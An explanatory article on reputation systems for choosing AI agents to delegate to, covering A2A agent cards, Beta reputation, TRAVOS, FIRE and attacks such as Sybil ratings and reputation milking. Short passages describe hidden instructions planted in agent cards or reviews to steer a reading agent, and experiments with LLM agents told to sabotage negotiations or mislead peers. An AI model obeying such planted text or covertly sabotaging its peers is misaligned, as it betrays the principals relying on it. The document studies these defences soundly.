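# Reputation systems for choosing which AI agents to delegate to

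## Choosing an unknown agent from its record

A reputation system collects reports of past behaviour and turns them into a score or ranking, so that someone dealing with a stranger can draw on other people's experience of that stranger. Seller ratings on shopping sites are a familiar example. Computer scientists have worked on reputation systems for software agents since the 1990s, and the problem has become practical now that AI agents built on large language models (LLMs) hand tasks to agents that other organisations run.

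Suppose a small importer uses an agent to get a thirty-page supply contract translated from Portuguese by Friday. The importer is the agent's principal, meaning the party that controls it. The agent (the delegator) searches a registry and finds twenty other agents (the providers) that offer legal translation. All twenty describe themselves as accurate and experienced. The delegator has never worked with any of them, and a bad translation is hard to spot without being able to read the original.

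*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts agent deployments by how much governance the agents share. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent and can inspect or switch off any of them. In the middle, several organisations agree on rules. At the other end are open environments, where agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The importer is choosing in an open environment, where nobody has vetted the twenty translators on its behalf.

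### How agents find each other

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely supported standard for handing work between agents, in April 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Its central document is the agent card, which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes as a machine-readable file that lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The provider publishes the file at a fixed path on its own web domain. A delegator's software reads the card's skills section to decide whether to send work, and Ghumare remarks that the examples in that section are closer to product copy than to documentation.

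The A2A project describes three ways to get a provider's card. A delegator that knows the provider's domain can fetch the file directly, an operator can configure the address by hand, or the delegator can query a registry of many cards. Only the registry helps a delegator that does not yet know who the providers are, and A2A has no standard one. The open market is also still small. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers on its network that publish a card, of which 258 conform to version 1.0.

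The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which came from Anthropic, is related to A2A and covers an agent's use of tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, so a translation service might appear as an A2A agent, an MCP server or both. Model Context Protocol (2025) launched an official registry of these servers in preview. A newer proposal, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), would put a search service in front of all of these. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026) argue in the *ARD Specification* that most LLMs now choose tools by reading every description at once, which cannot work with thousands or millions of agents. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) points out that discovery also matters commercially, because whoever controls how agents find services influences which services they find.

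None of this machinery shows the importer's agent which translator is good. The existing checks are about identity. To list a server in the MCP Registry, a publisher must show that it controls the web domain or GitHub account in the server's name, and the registry leaves ratings and security scanning to others. The MCP Registry's *Moderation policy* says that the maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that do not run, but keep low-quality, buggy and insecure ones, and that users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A2A cards can carry a cryptographic signature, but Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide that a valid signature only shows that nobody has altered the card, so the importer's agent must still decide whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work.

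ARD's search results include a score that is easy to misread. According to API Evangelist, the specification forbids treating it as a safety or trust rating because it measures only how well an entry matches the query, so all twenty translators could score highly.

Reading the cards is also risky, because their text goes straight into the delegator's model. Ghumare describes an attack in which a card's descriptions and example prompts contain hidden instructions for whichever agent reads them.

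### The loop behind every score

Reputation systems differ enormously in their formulas, but they all run the same loop:

1. Interaction: a delegator gives a provider a task and gets something back.
2. Recording: someone notes how it went. This may be the delegator, a hired checker or an automatic test.
3. Combining: a formula turns the records about a provider into a score or a rank.
4. Choosing: a delegator, usually a different one, picks a provider with the help of the score.
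5. Renewal: the choice leads to a new interaction, and so to a new record.

If the importer's agent picks one translator, the other nineteen gain no record from the job, so an early lead tends to grow and a newcomer may never get a first chance (the "cold-start" problem). *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025), which compares the ways agents can come to trust each other, lists both effects among the weaknesses of reputation.

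*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a design proposal for software-work marketplaces, gives an example with invented numbers. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, as measured by automated tests. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, but also 30 security audits at 85%, all checked by human experts. A client now needs an audit of a program that manages $10 million. A single overall score would favour the first agent. The proposed system favours the second because it uses only audit records and gives expert checks more weight than automated ones. It can do this because each record includes the type of task and who judged the result. If the second agent then finds four serious flaws and the checkers confirm them, the result is added to its audit record, where future clients can see it.

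The research literature distinguishes trust from reputation, although the words are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) treats trust as one agent's prediction that another will give it a good outcome. Trust in this sense is specific to the delegator. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (2016) stresses that it is also specific to the service, so trusting a provider to translate contracts implies little about its tax advice. Reputation combines the records of the wider community. It can differ from one delegator's trust. For example, a delegator might keep using a translator with a mediocre public score because its own ten jobs with that translator all went well.

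Those ten jobs are direct evidence, meaning evidence the delegator observed for itself. Other agents' accounts of the translator are witness reports. Direct evidence is hard to fake but slow to gather, and the importer's agent has none. Witness reports are plentiful, but a witness may have lower standards, have bought a different service, be lying, or be the provider under another name.

### Four ways to corrupt it

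In a Sybil attack, one principal creates many identities and uses them as if they were independent. Suppose ten real clients have rated a translator, with an average of 3 out of 5. The owner then registers thirty fake clients, each of which gives a 5, and the average rises to 4.5. The attack works when the ratings are combined, because the formula counts forty opinions when there are only eleven, those of the ten clients and the owner. Researchers measure resistance by the attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to move a score or rank to a chosen level. With free accounts and a plain average, this cost is close to zero.

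In collusion, distinct parties cooperate to enter false information at the recording step. Two translation firms might hire each other for trivial jobs and leave glowing reviews, or both might report a rival for errors it never made. Verifying identities does not help, since the firms are who they claim to be. Chishti and colleagues worry about a variant in which a provider colludes with the verifier meant to check its work, and they suggest assigning verifiers at random.

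In whitewashing, a provider drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. For example, a translator that botched seven out of ten contracts can return the next day under a new name. The old record remains accurate, but it is attached to an abandoned identity, so a delegator can't tell the returning translator from an honest newcomer. A system can remove the incentive to whitewash by treating all newcomers as badly as known cheats, but this penalizes the honest ones.

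Reputation milking doesn't require false reports or a second identity. Suppose a translation agent does forty €20 jobs well, then takes €5,000 in advance for the next job and delivers nothing. Its success rate drops from 100% to 98%. Every record is true, and the interaction, recording and combining steps all worked as intended. The mistake came at the choosing step, when the client inferred from good behaviour on small jobs that the agent would behave well on a large one. Weighting each record by the money at stake would lower the agent's score faster, but only after the client had lost the €5,000.

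### What LLM agents might change

All four attacks are older than LLMs. There are reasons to expect LLM agents to make some of them worse, but a plausible argument is weaker evidence than an experiment, so it seems best to treat the following as open questions.

Scoring rules may not work as well when fake identities are good at the job. An operator can use a short script to start a thousand copies of a working agent, each able to hold a sensible conversation, complete a small real task and write a review in its own words. A defence that looks for idle or repetitive accounts would catch few of them.

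An agent's record may stop predicting its performance once the provider changes the system behind it. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the delegator cannot see its model, tools or memory. An operator could earn a high score with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap one under the same name. Hu and Rong advise resetting trust whenever a provider's model changes, but this only works if someone finds out about the change. They also point out that a well-regarded agent can be compromised by prompt injection, in which text in the agent's input overrides its instructions, so even a genuine record from an unchanged provider may be misleading.

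Agreement among raters may be weaker evidence if many of them run on the same model, because ten reports from ten separate firms might all miss the same problem.

A provider might be able to persuade its way to a better rating, since ratings may be free text that one LLM writes and another reads. Hu and Rong cite work showing that LLMs lean towards telling others what they seem to want to hear and that small nudges sway them. A translation agent could attach a friendly note to its work asking for five stars, or plant an instruction in a review for the next delegator to read. But agents could also make ratings more reliable, because they can file a review after every job with almost no effort, while human customers often leave none. A fuller record would improve the results of any rating formula.

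### Other grounds for trust

A delegator can rely on more than reputation, which is one of six kinds of trust that Hu and Rong distinguish. The table applies all six to the translation job.

| Kind of trust | What it rests on | In the translation job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The provider's description of itself | The agent card promises legal expertise | Nobody has checked it |
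| Brief | A credential, usually from a third party | A translators' association certifies the provider | The issuer may be careless, and the credential may outlast the good behaviour |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what ran | Secure hardware attests that a named model processed the file | Costly, and it needs a task that a machine can check |
| Stake | Money the provider loses if it misbehaves | The provider posts a €500 bond | Someone must establish fault, and a large enough prize outweighs the bond |
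| Reputation | Past ratings and outcomes | Forty earlier clients rated the work | Open to all four attacks, and slow to react |
| Constraint | Limits on what the provider can do | The provider sees only this file and cannot send messages | Limits damage but does nothing for quality |

They argue that no single kind is enough because each has a weakness. A claim takes no effort to make. A credential describes the provider only as it was on the day of issue. Proof shows what a program did, but a program can provably carry out a harmful instruction. A stake does not deter an attacker who is willing to lose it, and it cannot undo a catastrophe. Reputation does not protect the first victim of a new cheat. Constraint can make an agent too limited to be useful.

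Because the mechanisms have different gaps, Hu and Rong propose combining them, with stronger safeguards for tasks that could do more harm. For public queries and drafts, claims and credentials are enough. Small reversible payments require signed instructions, a modest bond and a minimum reputation. Serious transactions require proof or a panel of validators, plus a stake that matches the worst-case loss, and life-critical work also requires human approval. Reputation may help rank candidates for serious transactions, but in their scheme it never replaces proof.

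Hu and Rong based their comparison on a reading of protocols and earlier research, and ran no experiment to show that the stack works better than its parts. The layers also depend on each other more than a table suggests. For example, a bond is only as good as the procedure for deciding who was at fault, and colluding judges can corrupt that procedure much as colluding raters corrupt a score.

The contract also fits the scheme poorly. A mistranslated liability clause could cost the importer far more than the fee, which puts the job among the serious ones, where Hu and Rong ask for proof. Secure hardware can attest that a certain model processed the file, but not that the English clause means the same as the Portuguese one. The nearest substitute on their list is a panel of validators, here other translators, which the importer's agent would have to choose from the same registry. Hu and Rong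 grant that reputation is useful where formal checking is impractical or quality is a matter of judgement, and this describes much of the work people would want to delegate.

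## The Beta reputation system

Any reputation system needs a formula for the combining step, and a simple one from e-commerce research still appears in designs for LLM agents. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, complained that most scoring rules of the time were ad hoc (eBay just added ratings together) and proposed one with a basis in statistics. Their rule needs two counts for each provider: r good outcomes and s bad ones. The score is

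(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and it estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good. A provider with 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. One with 2 good and 8 bad scores 3/12, or 0.25. A provider with no record scores 0.5, which gives the second provider an obvious reason to come back under a new name.

### Why ten outcomes mean more than one

The extra 1 and 2 in the formula come from the Beta distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use to describe an unknown probability. Suppose each provider has an unknown true success rate p. At first, the system treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the curve is flat. Each good outcome multiplies the height of the curve at each point by p, which shifts it towards higher values, and each bad outcome multiplies it by 1 − p, which shifts it towards lower ones. After r good and s bad outcomes, the curve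 has the shape pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, and the average value of p under this curve is the score. This is equivalent to giving every newcomer one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

One good outcome therefore gives a score of 0.67, and ten give 0.92. The curve also gets narrower as evidence accumulates. After one success, there is a one in four chance that the provider fails more often than it succeeds, but after ten successes in a row, that chance falls to about one in 2,000.

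A delegator can take that uncertainty into account when choosing an agent. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a design that keeps a plain success rate for each agent but uses the bottom of a 95% confidence range (the Wilson lower bound) for high-stakes decisions. An agent with one success in one attempt then scores 0.21, and an agent with ten in ten scores 0.72.

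To combine reports from several raters, Jøsang and Ismail add up the counts. The counts can be fractions, so a half-satisfied client might report 0.5 good and 0.5 bad. Adding them up makes sense only if the reports are independent, and the paper assumes that the system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity. An open registry offers no such guarantee. If the owner of the provider with 2 good and 8 bad outcomes submits 43 good ratings through fake clients, the record becomes 45 good and 8 bad. The score jumps from 0.25 to 46/55, or 0.84, slightly above the honest provider's 0.83. (What those 43 ratings would cost depends on the registry.)

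The forged record also looks better supported because it contains 53 outcomes and the honest one only ten. A cautious delegator that uses the 95% bound would mark the honest provider down to 0.60 and the cheat only to 0.73, so a safeguard against records with few outcomes widens the cheat's lead. The design in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tries to avoid this by counting only outcomes confirmed by an outside judge, but the delegator must then trust the judge.

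### Forgetting, and what it does to milking

Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly by making honest sales beforehand. The second method is called reputation milking. The plain formula is slow to lower the rating of a seller who does this because it gives old successes as much weight as new evidence.

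The Beta reputation system discounts old reports with a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. When a new report arrives, the system multiplies its counts of good and bad outcomes by λ, then adds the new report. If λ is 1, old reports keep their full weight, and if λ is 0, only the latest report matters. At 0.9, an outcome from ten jobs ago counts for about a third as much as a new one.

Take the translation agent that does forty small jobs well and then starts cheating every client. Its score changes as follows:

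| Clients cheated so far | Nothing forgotten (λ = 1) | Forgetting (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

If delegators require a score of at least 0.8, the agent can cheat ten of them when the system has no forgetting factor and two when it has one. The forgetting factor therefore protects the third through tenth delegators, but not the first two.

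Forgetting also has drawbacks. It limits how much a long record can raise a provider's score, so with λ at 0.9, five hundred perfect jobs and fifty perfect jobs both score about 0.92. Bad behaviour fades too. The provider with 2 good and 8 bad outcomes would need 33 straight successes to reach 0.8 if nothing faded, but only 17 with λ at 0.9.

Jøsang and Ismail also suggest weighting each rating by the value of its transaction. In the first section's example of forty €20 jobs and a €5,000 theft, the theft would count 250 times as much as one good job, and the score would fall from 0.98 to 0.14 even without forgetting.

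### Discounting a doubtful rater

The 43 forged ratings worked because each counted as much as a real one. Jøsang and Ismail propose shrinking each report according to the rater's own reputation. If the rater's record is R good and S bad, its report of r good outcomes counts as only

2Rr / ((S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R)

good outcomes, and the same formula with s in place of r on top shrinks the bad ones. A single good rating from a rater with 1,000 good outcomes and no bad ones keeps practically its full weight. From a rater with 5 good and none bad it counts as 0.63, and from one with 3 of each as 0.29. A rater with no record counts for nothing. The formula also limits what one boastful report can achieve: a rater with a record of 9 good and 1 bad can never add more than 6 good outcomes with a single report, however many it claims to have seen.

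In theory this defeats the forger, because ratings from the 43 new identities carry zero weight. But it also ignores genuine first-time clients' ratings. In the paper's scheme, agents rate each other after trading, and the centre that collects the ratings discounts each one by the rater's reputation as a trading partner. This assumes that good trading partners are truthful raters, which is questionable, because an agent can translate contracts very well and still lie about its competitors. A useful discount would need a separate record of how truthful each rater has been, which someone would have to build.

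### Dropping raters far from the majority

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska (2004) proposed a filter that needs no record of the raters. It adds up all the reports on a provider to compute the provider's overall score. It then draws a Beta curve for each rater from that rater's reports alone, and checks whether the overall score falls in a tail of the curve, say the outermost 1% at either end. If it does, the filter drops the rater, because the rater's experience is too far from everyone else's to be plausible. It then recomputes the score and repeats the check until every remaining rater passes.

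Suppose five clients have each hired the same provider ten times and each report 2 good outcomes and 8 bad, while a sixth rater, a friend of the provider, reports 10 good. The combined score is 0.34. The friend's curve lies almost entirely above 0.66, far from the combined score, so the filter drops the friend's ratings and the score falls to 0.21.

If the numbers are reversed, with five friends and one honest client, the combined score is 0.85. The honest client is now the outlier, so the filter drops the only accurate report and the score rises to 0.98. The method assumes that most raters are honest, and when they aren't, it makes the result worse than using no filter.

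The filter can also fail because a single good rating is such weak evidence that its curve is very wide, with the middle 98% running from 0.10 to nearly 1. If the 43 forged ratings come from 43 identities that rate once each, and ten real clients supplied the genuine outcomes, the filter with a 1% cut-off finds no outliers on either side, and the cheat keeps its score of 0.84.

### Checking witnesses against experience

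A liar can outvote honest raters, but it cannot easily change what happens when the delegator hires the provider itself. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, used this to judge witnesses. They criticise majority filters for failing exactly when a provider is new: if no honest agent has dealt with it, the only agents with an opinion may be those with a reason to lie. Their method works like this:

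1. The delegator computes a Beta score from its own dealings with the provider. It also works out how much of the curve lies close to that score. If enough does, it is confident and asks nobody else.
2. Otherwise it asks witnesses for their counts of good and bad outcomes.
3. For each witness, it looks up earlier occasions when that witness gave a similar report about any provider and the delegator then hired that provider. "Similar" means in the same fifth of the scale, for example between 0.8 and 1.
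4. It draws a Beta curve from how those jobs turned out. The share of the curve inside the same fifth is the estimated probability that the witness is accurate.
5. It shrinks the report towards "no information" by that probability, then adds what remains to its own counts.

For example, a witness reports 9 good outcomes and 1 bad, which gives a score of 0.83. If the delegator has acted on ten similarly favorable reports from this witness and nine of the jobs went well, the accuracy estimate is 0.68 and the report counts as roughly 3.7 good outcomes and 0.8 bad. If the delegator has never tested the witness, the accuracy estimate is 0.2 and the same report counts as 0.6 good and 0.2 bad. If the delegator has acted on ten such reports and eight of the jobs went badly, the report counts for almost nothing.

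TRAVOS assumes that a provider treats all its clients alike, or at least that a witness's experience has some consistent relation to the delegator's. It also assumes that a provider's behaviour does not change over time. Teacy and colleagues call this second assumption unsafe, and TRAVOS has no forgetting factor to compensate if behaviour does change.

A simulation compared TRAVOS with the Beta system plus the majority filter, using 101 providers whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A delegator with no experience of the providers had to estimate each rate from the reports of 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random noise, and some gave the most misleading reports they could, such as 0.1 for a score of 0.9. The comparison also included a delegator that always guessed 0.5.

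When half the witnesses lied, both methods did better than always guessing 0.5. TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the filter throughout, and it improved as the delegator gained more past dealings with each witness, while the filter did not. When all 20 witnesses lied, both methods did worse than guessing 0.5, although TRAVOS was more accurate than the filter. The filter had a small advantage only when every witness was noisy and the delegator had fewer than ten past dealings with each, probably because random errors, unlike deliberate lies, cancel out in an average.

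In a separate test of TRAVOS, half the witnesses lied. When the delegator had ten past dealings with each witness, combining their reports with its own evidence was for a while less accurate than using its own evidence alone. This problem disappeared at twenty dealings per witness, but the importer's agent from the first section has had none.

In that position TRAVOS gives every witness the same low weight, so the number of reports again determines which provider scores higher. Suppose each outcome in the earlier example comes from a different, untested witness. The provider with the 43 forged ratings then scores 0.70 and the honest one 0.64. The gap is wider than under the plain formula because TRAVOS reduces the honest provider's ten reports to almost nothing, while the dishonest provider has many more reports.

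Negative reports are also hard to check, because the delegator can test a witness only by hiring the provider that the witness described. If a witness falsely calls a good translator incompetent, a sensible delegator hires another and never discovers the lie.

### What happened when cheats planned ahead

Designers of these models mostly tested them against sellers that cheat at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested them against sellers that plan their cheating. Their simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random and 250 that planned their attacks, and it ran for 1,000 days. Buyers did not learn that a seller had cheated them until 14 days after paying.

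Kerr and Cohen attacked five trust models, including the Beta system and TRAVOS. In Tran and Cohen's model, each buyer learns only from its own purchases. In Yu and Singh's, a buyer with little experience asks its neighbours, who may refer it to their own neighbours. The fifth model, Basic Trunits, was designed by Kerr and Cohen themselves. It requires a seller to put "trust units" in escrow for every sale, and the seller loses them if it cheats.

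The attackers used four tactics:

- *Proliferation*: list the same goods under many accounts and deliver honestly. With nine accounts against one equally rated rival, a seller wins 90% of the sales.
- *Reputation lag*: behave for 45 days, cheat for 15 while the complaints are still on their way, then open new accounts.
- *Re-entry*: cheat from the start and keep replacing the account.
- *Value imbalance*: be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones, which is reputation milking.

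The table shows the average attacker's profit over the second half of the run, as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A value above 100 means the tactic was more profitable than honest trade.

| Tactic | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Proliferation | 332 | 307 | 318 | 492 | 521 |
| Reputation lag | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
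| Re-entry | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| Value imbalance | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| All except proliferation, at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Random cheating earned less than honest trade under four of the five models, which is why the usual tests had looked reassuring. But every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four planned tactics. The last row matters most in practice, because an attacker that doesn't know which model the buyers use can run several tactics through separate accounts and profit from the ones that work.

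Beta and TRAVOS resisted reputation lag because buyers shared their experiences, soon knew which sellers were reliable, and preferred them to the attackers' new accounts. Re-entry still worked, partly because re-entry attackers advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply. This crowded out honest sellers, so buyers had fewer chances to learn who was reliable. Basic Trunits handled value imbalance well because it ties each gain or loss of trust to the size of the sale.

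TRAVOS did worse than plain Beta against all four planned tactics. All the buyers in the simulation reported truthfully, so treating their reports cautiously only delayed useful warnings. A TRAVOS buyer also stopped using others' reports once it had enough experience of a seller, so it noticed that the seller had changed only after being cheated itself. Protection against lying raters therefore makes performance worse when the raters are honest, and a delegator in an open registry can't know in advance whether they are.

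If anything, the results make the models look more robust than they are. No rater lied or colluded, every buyer saw every other buyer's reports, and Kerr and Cohen did not tune their attacks. However, two thirds of the sellers were dishonest in some way, which is a high share. Kerr and Cohen also ran Beta without discounting raters by reputation, partly because their buyers never sold anything and it was unclear where a buyer's reputation would come from. The percentages would differ in another market, but the tactics would very likely still work.

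### Beta scores with LLM agents

Researchers have started using Beta scores in systems of LLM agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), for example, proposes using them to decide how much each agent's vote counts in a shared knowledge base. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how the scores behave when an LLM supplies the ratings.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five LLM agents negotiated twenty deals in a row. A deal needed four votes out of five, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, every agent read the public transcript and reported how many good and bad things each of the others had done. A Beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 turned these counts into scores for the next negotiation.

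In the main setting, with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast playing all the parties, honest agents' scores ranked the saboteur strictly below everyone else in 90% to 95% of their assessments. When the models instead judged trust by their own criteria, Gemini did better (98%) but Grok did worse (75% to 89%). So it may be safer to have the LLM supply the evidence and a formula compute the score, at least when nobody knows which model is a good judge.

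However, the raters were lenient. Honest agents ended up with scores of 0.75 to 0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the 0.5 of an agent with no history, because the agents recorded much less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by the others. These scores can still rank five known parties, but in a registry, a delegator might be unable to tell a provider that has sabotaged twenty jobs from a newcomer.

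Good scores also helped only if the agents knew how to use them. In a second setting, with fewer hard bargainers, Grok agents reached a deal in 45.5% of games with no trust scores and in 35.5% with Beta scores but no advice on using them. When Sarker and colleagues added instructions for using the same scores, the rate rose to 66%. Gemini agents also formed good scores but benefited much less from the instructions.

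Those agents relied on what they had seen in the transcripts and did not have to judge other agents' reports. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses such reports. Its agents pass messages to each other while working on a question together. Each agent has an LLM auditor that marks incoming messages as sound or faulty and keeps a fading Beta score for every peer. An agent can also ask other agents, as witnesses, for their scores. It accepts a witness's report if the witness has proved trustworthy or if the report is close enough to its own current belief, and then adds the report at reduced weight.

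They tested the system on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and instructed some agents to mislead the rest. With three truthful agents and two misleading ones, accuracy was 84.3% with the reputation scores and 69.3% without them. With two truthful agents and three misleading ones, accuracy was 83.0% with the scores and 33.3% without them.

This system withstood a dishonest majority, which looks like a much better result than the majority filter could achieve. But the auditor ran on the same LLM as the agents, and that model answers 81.7% of the questions correctly with no help, so the auditor could often spot a misleading message by knowing the answer. The importer's agent hires a translator because it can't judge the translation, so it has no such check. Both experiments also used fixed groups of agents, so neither shows how LLM agents would respond to Kerr and Cohen's re-entry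 or proliferation tactics.

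## FIRE: four sources of evidence about an agent

The Beta system and TRAVOS need ratings to work on, but an agent like the importer's has none of its own and may not know whom to ask for more. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, designed a model called FIRE for agents in this position. It draws on up to four sources:

- *Interaction trust* comes from direct evidence.
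- *Witness reputation* comes from witness reports, which the delegator collects from the provider's earlier clients.
- *Role-based trust* comes from rules that the delegator's owner writes, such as "trust agents that belong to our own company".
- *Certified reputation* comes from signed references. The provider gathers them from its clients and hands them over on request, as a job applicant would.

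FIRE builds on REGRET, a model that Sabater and Sierra published in 2001. REGRET combined direct experience, witness reports and social roles, but most of it needed a map of the relationships between agents, and Sabater and Sierra did not explain how an agent would get one. Huynh and colleagues kept REGRET's treatment of direct experience, changed how it discounts old ratings, and added the references.

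A FIRE agent finds witnesses without a map by asking two of its acquaintances. Each one either sends back its own ratings of the provider or names two other agents more likely to have some. The search stops when the delegator has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals is five links long.

### How FIRE computes a score

In FIRE, a rating (a, b, c, i, v) records that client a gave provider b the value v for aspect c of interaction i. Each aspect, such as quality, honesty or punctuality, gets its own value, from −1 (worst possible) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (best possible).

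For each source, the score is a weighted average of the ratings. Newer ratings get more weight, according to the formula

ω = e^(−Δt/λ)

where Δt is the age of the rating and λ sets the speed of forgetting. With the published default, a rating loses half its weight every five rounds of the simulation. Role-based rules do not age. The owner gives each rule an expected value and a strength between 0 and 1, and the strength serves as its weight.

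Every score comes with a reliability between 0 and 1, which is the product of two numbers. One of them grows with the amount of evidence:

1 − e^(−γS)

Here S is the sum of the weights and γ is 0.69 by default, so one fresh rating gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. The other number, which falls when the ratings disagree, is 1 minus half the average distance between the ratings and the score. It is 1 if all the ratings agree and 0.5 if half are +1 and half are −1.

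FIRE then takes a weighted average of the scores from the four sources. The weight of each source is its reliability times a fixed coefficient, which by default is 2 for interaction trust, 2 for role-based trust, 1 for witness reputation and 0.5 for certified reputation. Huynh and colleagues chose these values by judgement. They considered a delegator's own experience the most relevant evidence, and they expected references to overstate the provider's performance. The overall reliability is the sum of the four weights divided by 5.5, the sum of the coefficients.

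### A translator with two witnesses and three references

Suppose the importer's agent is considering a translator it has never used, and the importer has written no rule that applies. The agent finds two earlier clients, who rate the translator's quality at +0.4 and 0. The translator supplies three references, with ratings of +1, +0.9 and +0.8. All the ratings are recent.

| Source | Score | Reliability | Coefficient | Weight |
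|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | none | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Role-based trust | none | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Witness reputation | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Certified reputation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.47, with a reliability of 0.20. The witnesses' ratings carry 61% of the total weight. More references would not outweigh them, because the references' weight can never exceed 0.5. But if the witnesses' ratings were ten rounds old, their weight would fall to 0.26, the references would carry the most weight, and the score would rise to 0.63.

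Direct evidence quickly outweighs both. If the importer hires the translator once and rates the work at −0.5, that single rating gets almost half the total weight and the score falls to 0.01.

The low coefficient for references does not limit their effect on the score when the delegator finds no witnesses. FIRE then has nothing to average the references with, so the translator scores 0.90. The only warning is the reliability, which is 0.08. A careful delegator could refuse to act on a score with such low reliability, but the agents in FIRE's simulations used only the score to choose among the providers they had evidence on.

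### What the simulations found

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of a single service. Each job gave the client a gain between −10 and +10. Ten providers were good (averaging 5 to 10), 40 were ordinary (0 to 5), 45 were bad (−10 to 0), and five were erratic. The agents were placed on a sphere, and service quality declined with the distance between client and provider, so two honest clients could disagree about the same provider.

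Of three groups of 500 clients, one used FIRE, one chose providers at random, and one used SPORAS, an older system in which a central service keeps a single public score for each provider. By the fifth job, FIRE clients gained an average of 5.06 per job and SPORAS clients 3.53. By the tenth, the figures were 5.53 and 3.62. Clients that chose at random did worst throughout.

FIRE did better than SPORAS even though, after ten rounds, a FIRE client based each assessment on about three ratings, while SPORAS used about sixteen. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to FIRE giving more weight to the client's own experience, which reflected the quality available at the client's location, whereas SPORAS weighted ratings from clients all over the sphere equally, regardless of distance.

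References made the largest difference at the start. On their fifth job, clients that used only direct experience and witnesses gained 0.40, while clients that also used references gained 5.02. References were also faster to use, since the delegator didn't have to search for witnesses. A simulation with direct experience and references ran about 15 times faster than one with direct experience and witnesses.

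References probably worked so well, even though providers could pick their best ones, because most providers in this market were consistent. Quality typically varied by only one or two points around a provider's average, so a bad provider had few excellent results to show. References would be more misleading in a market with less consistent providers. For example, a translator that scores +0.9 on 30% of its jobs and −0.5 on the rest has an average of −0.08, but it can still present three references of +0.9.

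Further tests changed the market while it ran. In separate runs, up to 2% of providers or 5% of clients left and were replaced each round, agents moved around the sphere, or providers' quality drifted. FIRE clients still gained about 6 per job when providers left, moved or drifted in quality. The gain fell most, to about 4, when each provider had a 2% chance per round of switching type, for example from good to bad. With all the changes at once, FIRE clients gained between 4 and 5, while SPORAS clients did no better than those choosing at random.

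In all these tests, all clients reported their ratings truthfully. Huynh and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic for an open system and left the problem of false ratings to later work.

### Witnesses and references that lie

In that later work, *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt treat reporting as another service that an agent can perform well or badly. After hiring the provider, the delegator compares each witness's rating with its own. If the two differ by less than 0.5, the witness gets a credibility rating of 1 minus the difference. Otherwise, it gets −1. The witness's credibility is the average of these ratings, with recent ones counting for more. FIRE multiplies the weight of a witness's reports by its credibility and ignores witnesses whose credibility is zero or less. A witness that the delegator has never tested starts with a credibility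 of 0.5.

Like TRAVOS, this method works only if the delegator can judge the work. It also tolerates small lies. A witness that always adds 0.4 to the true rating keeps a credibility of 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 of an honest witness the delegator doesn't know.

Huynh and colleagues tested the method with different proportions of lying witnesses. When every witness exaggerated, clients using FIRE did well at first, then got worse, and then recovered, while clients using SPORAS never recovered. The FIRE clients started with good providers, but switched to worse ones because witnesses falsely reported that the others performed better. After enough disappointments, they stopped listening to witnesses and relied on their own experience.

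False negative reports did less harm, but the liars in that test lowered every provider's ratings by similar amounts, so the good providers still ranked highest. A translator that wanted to hurt a rival would lower only that rival's ratings.

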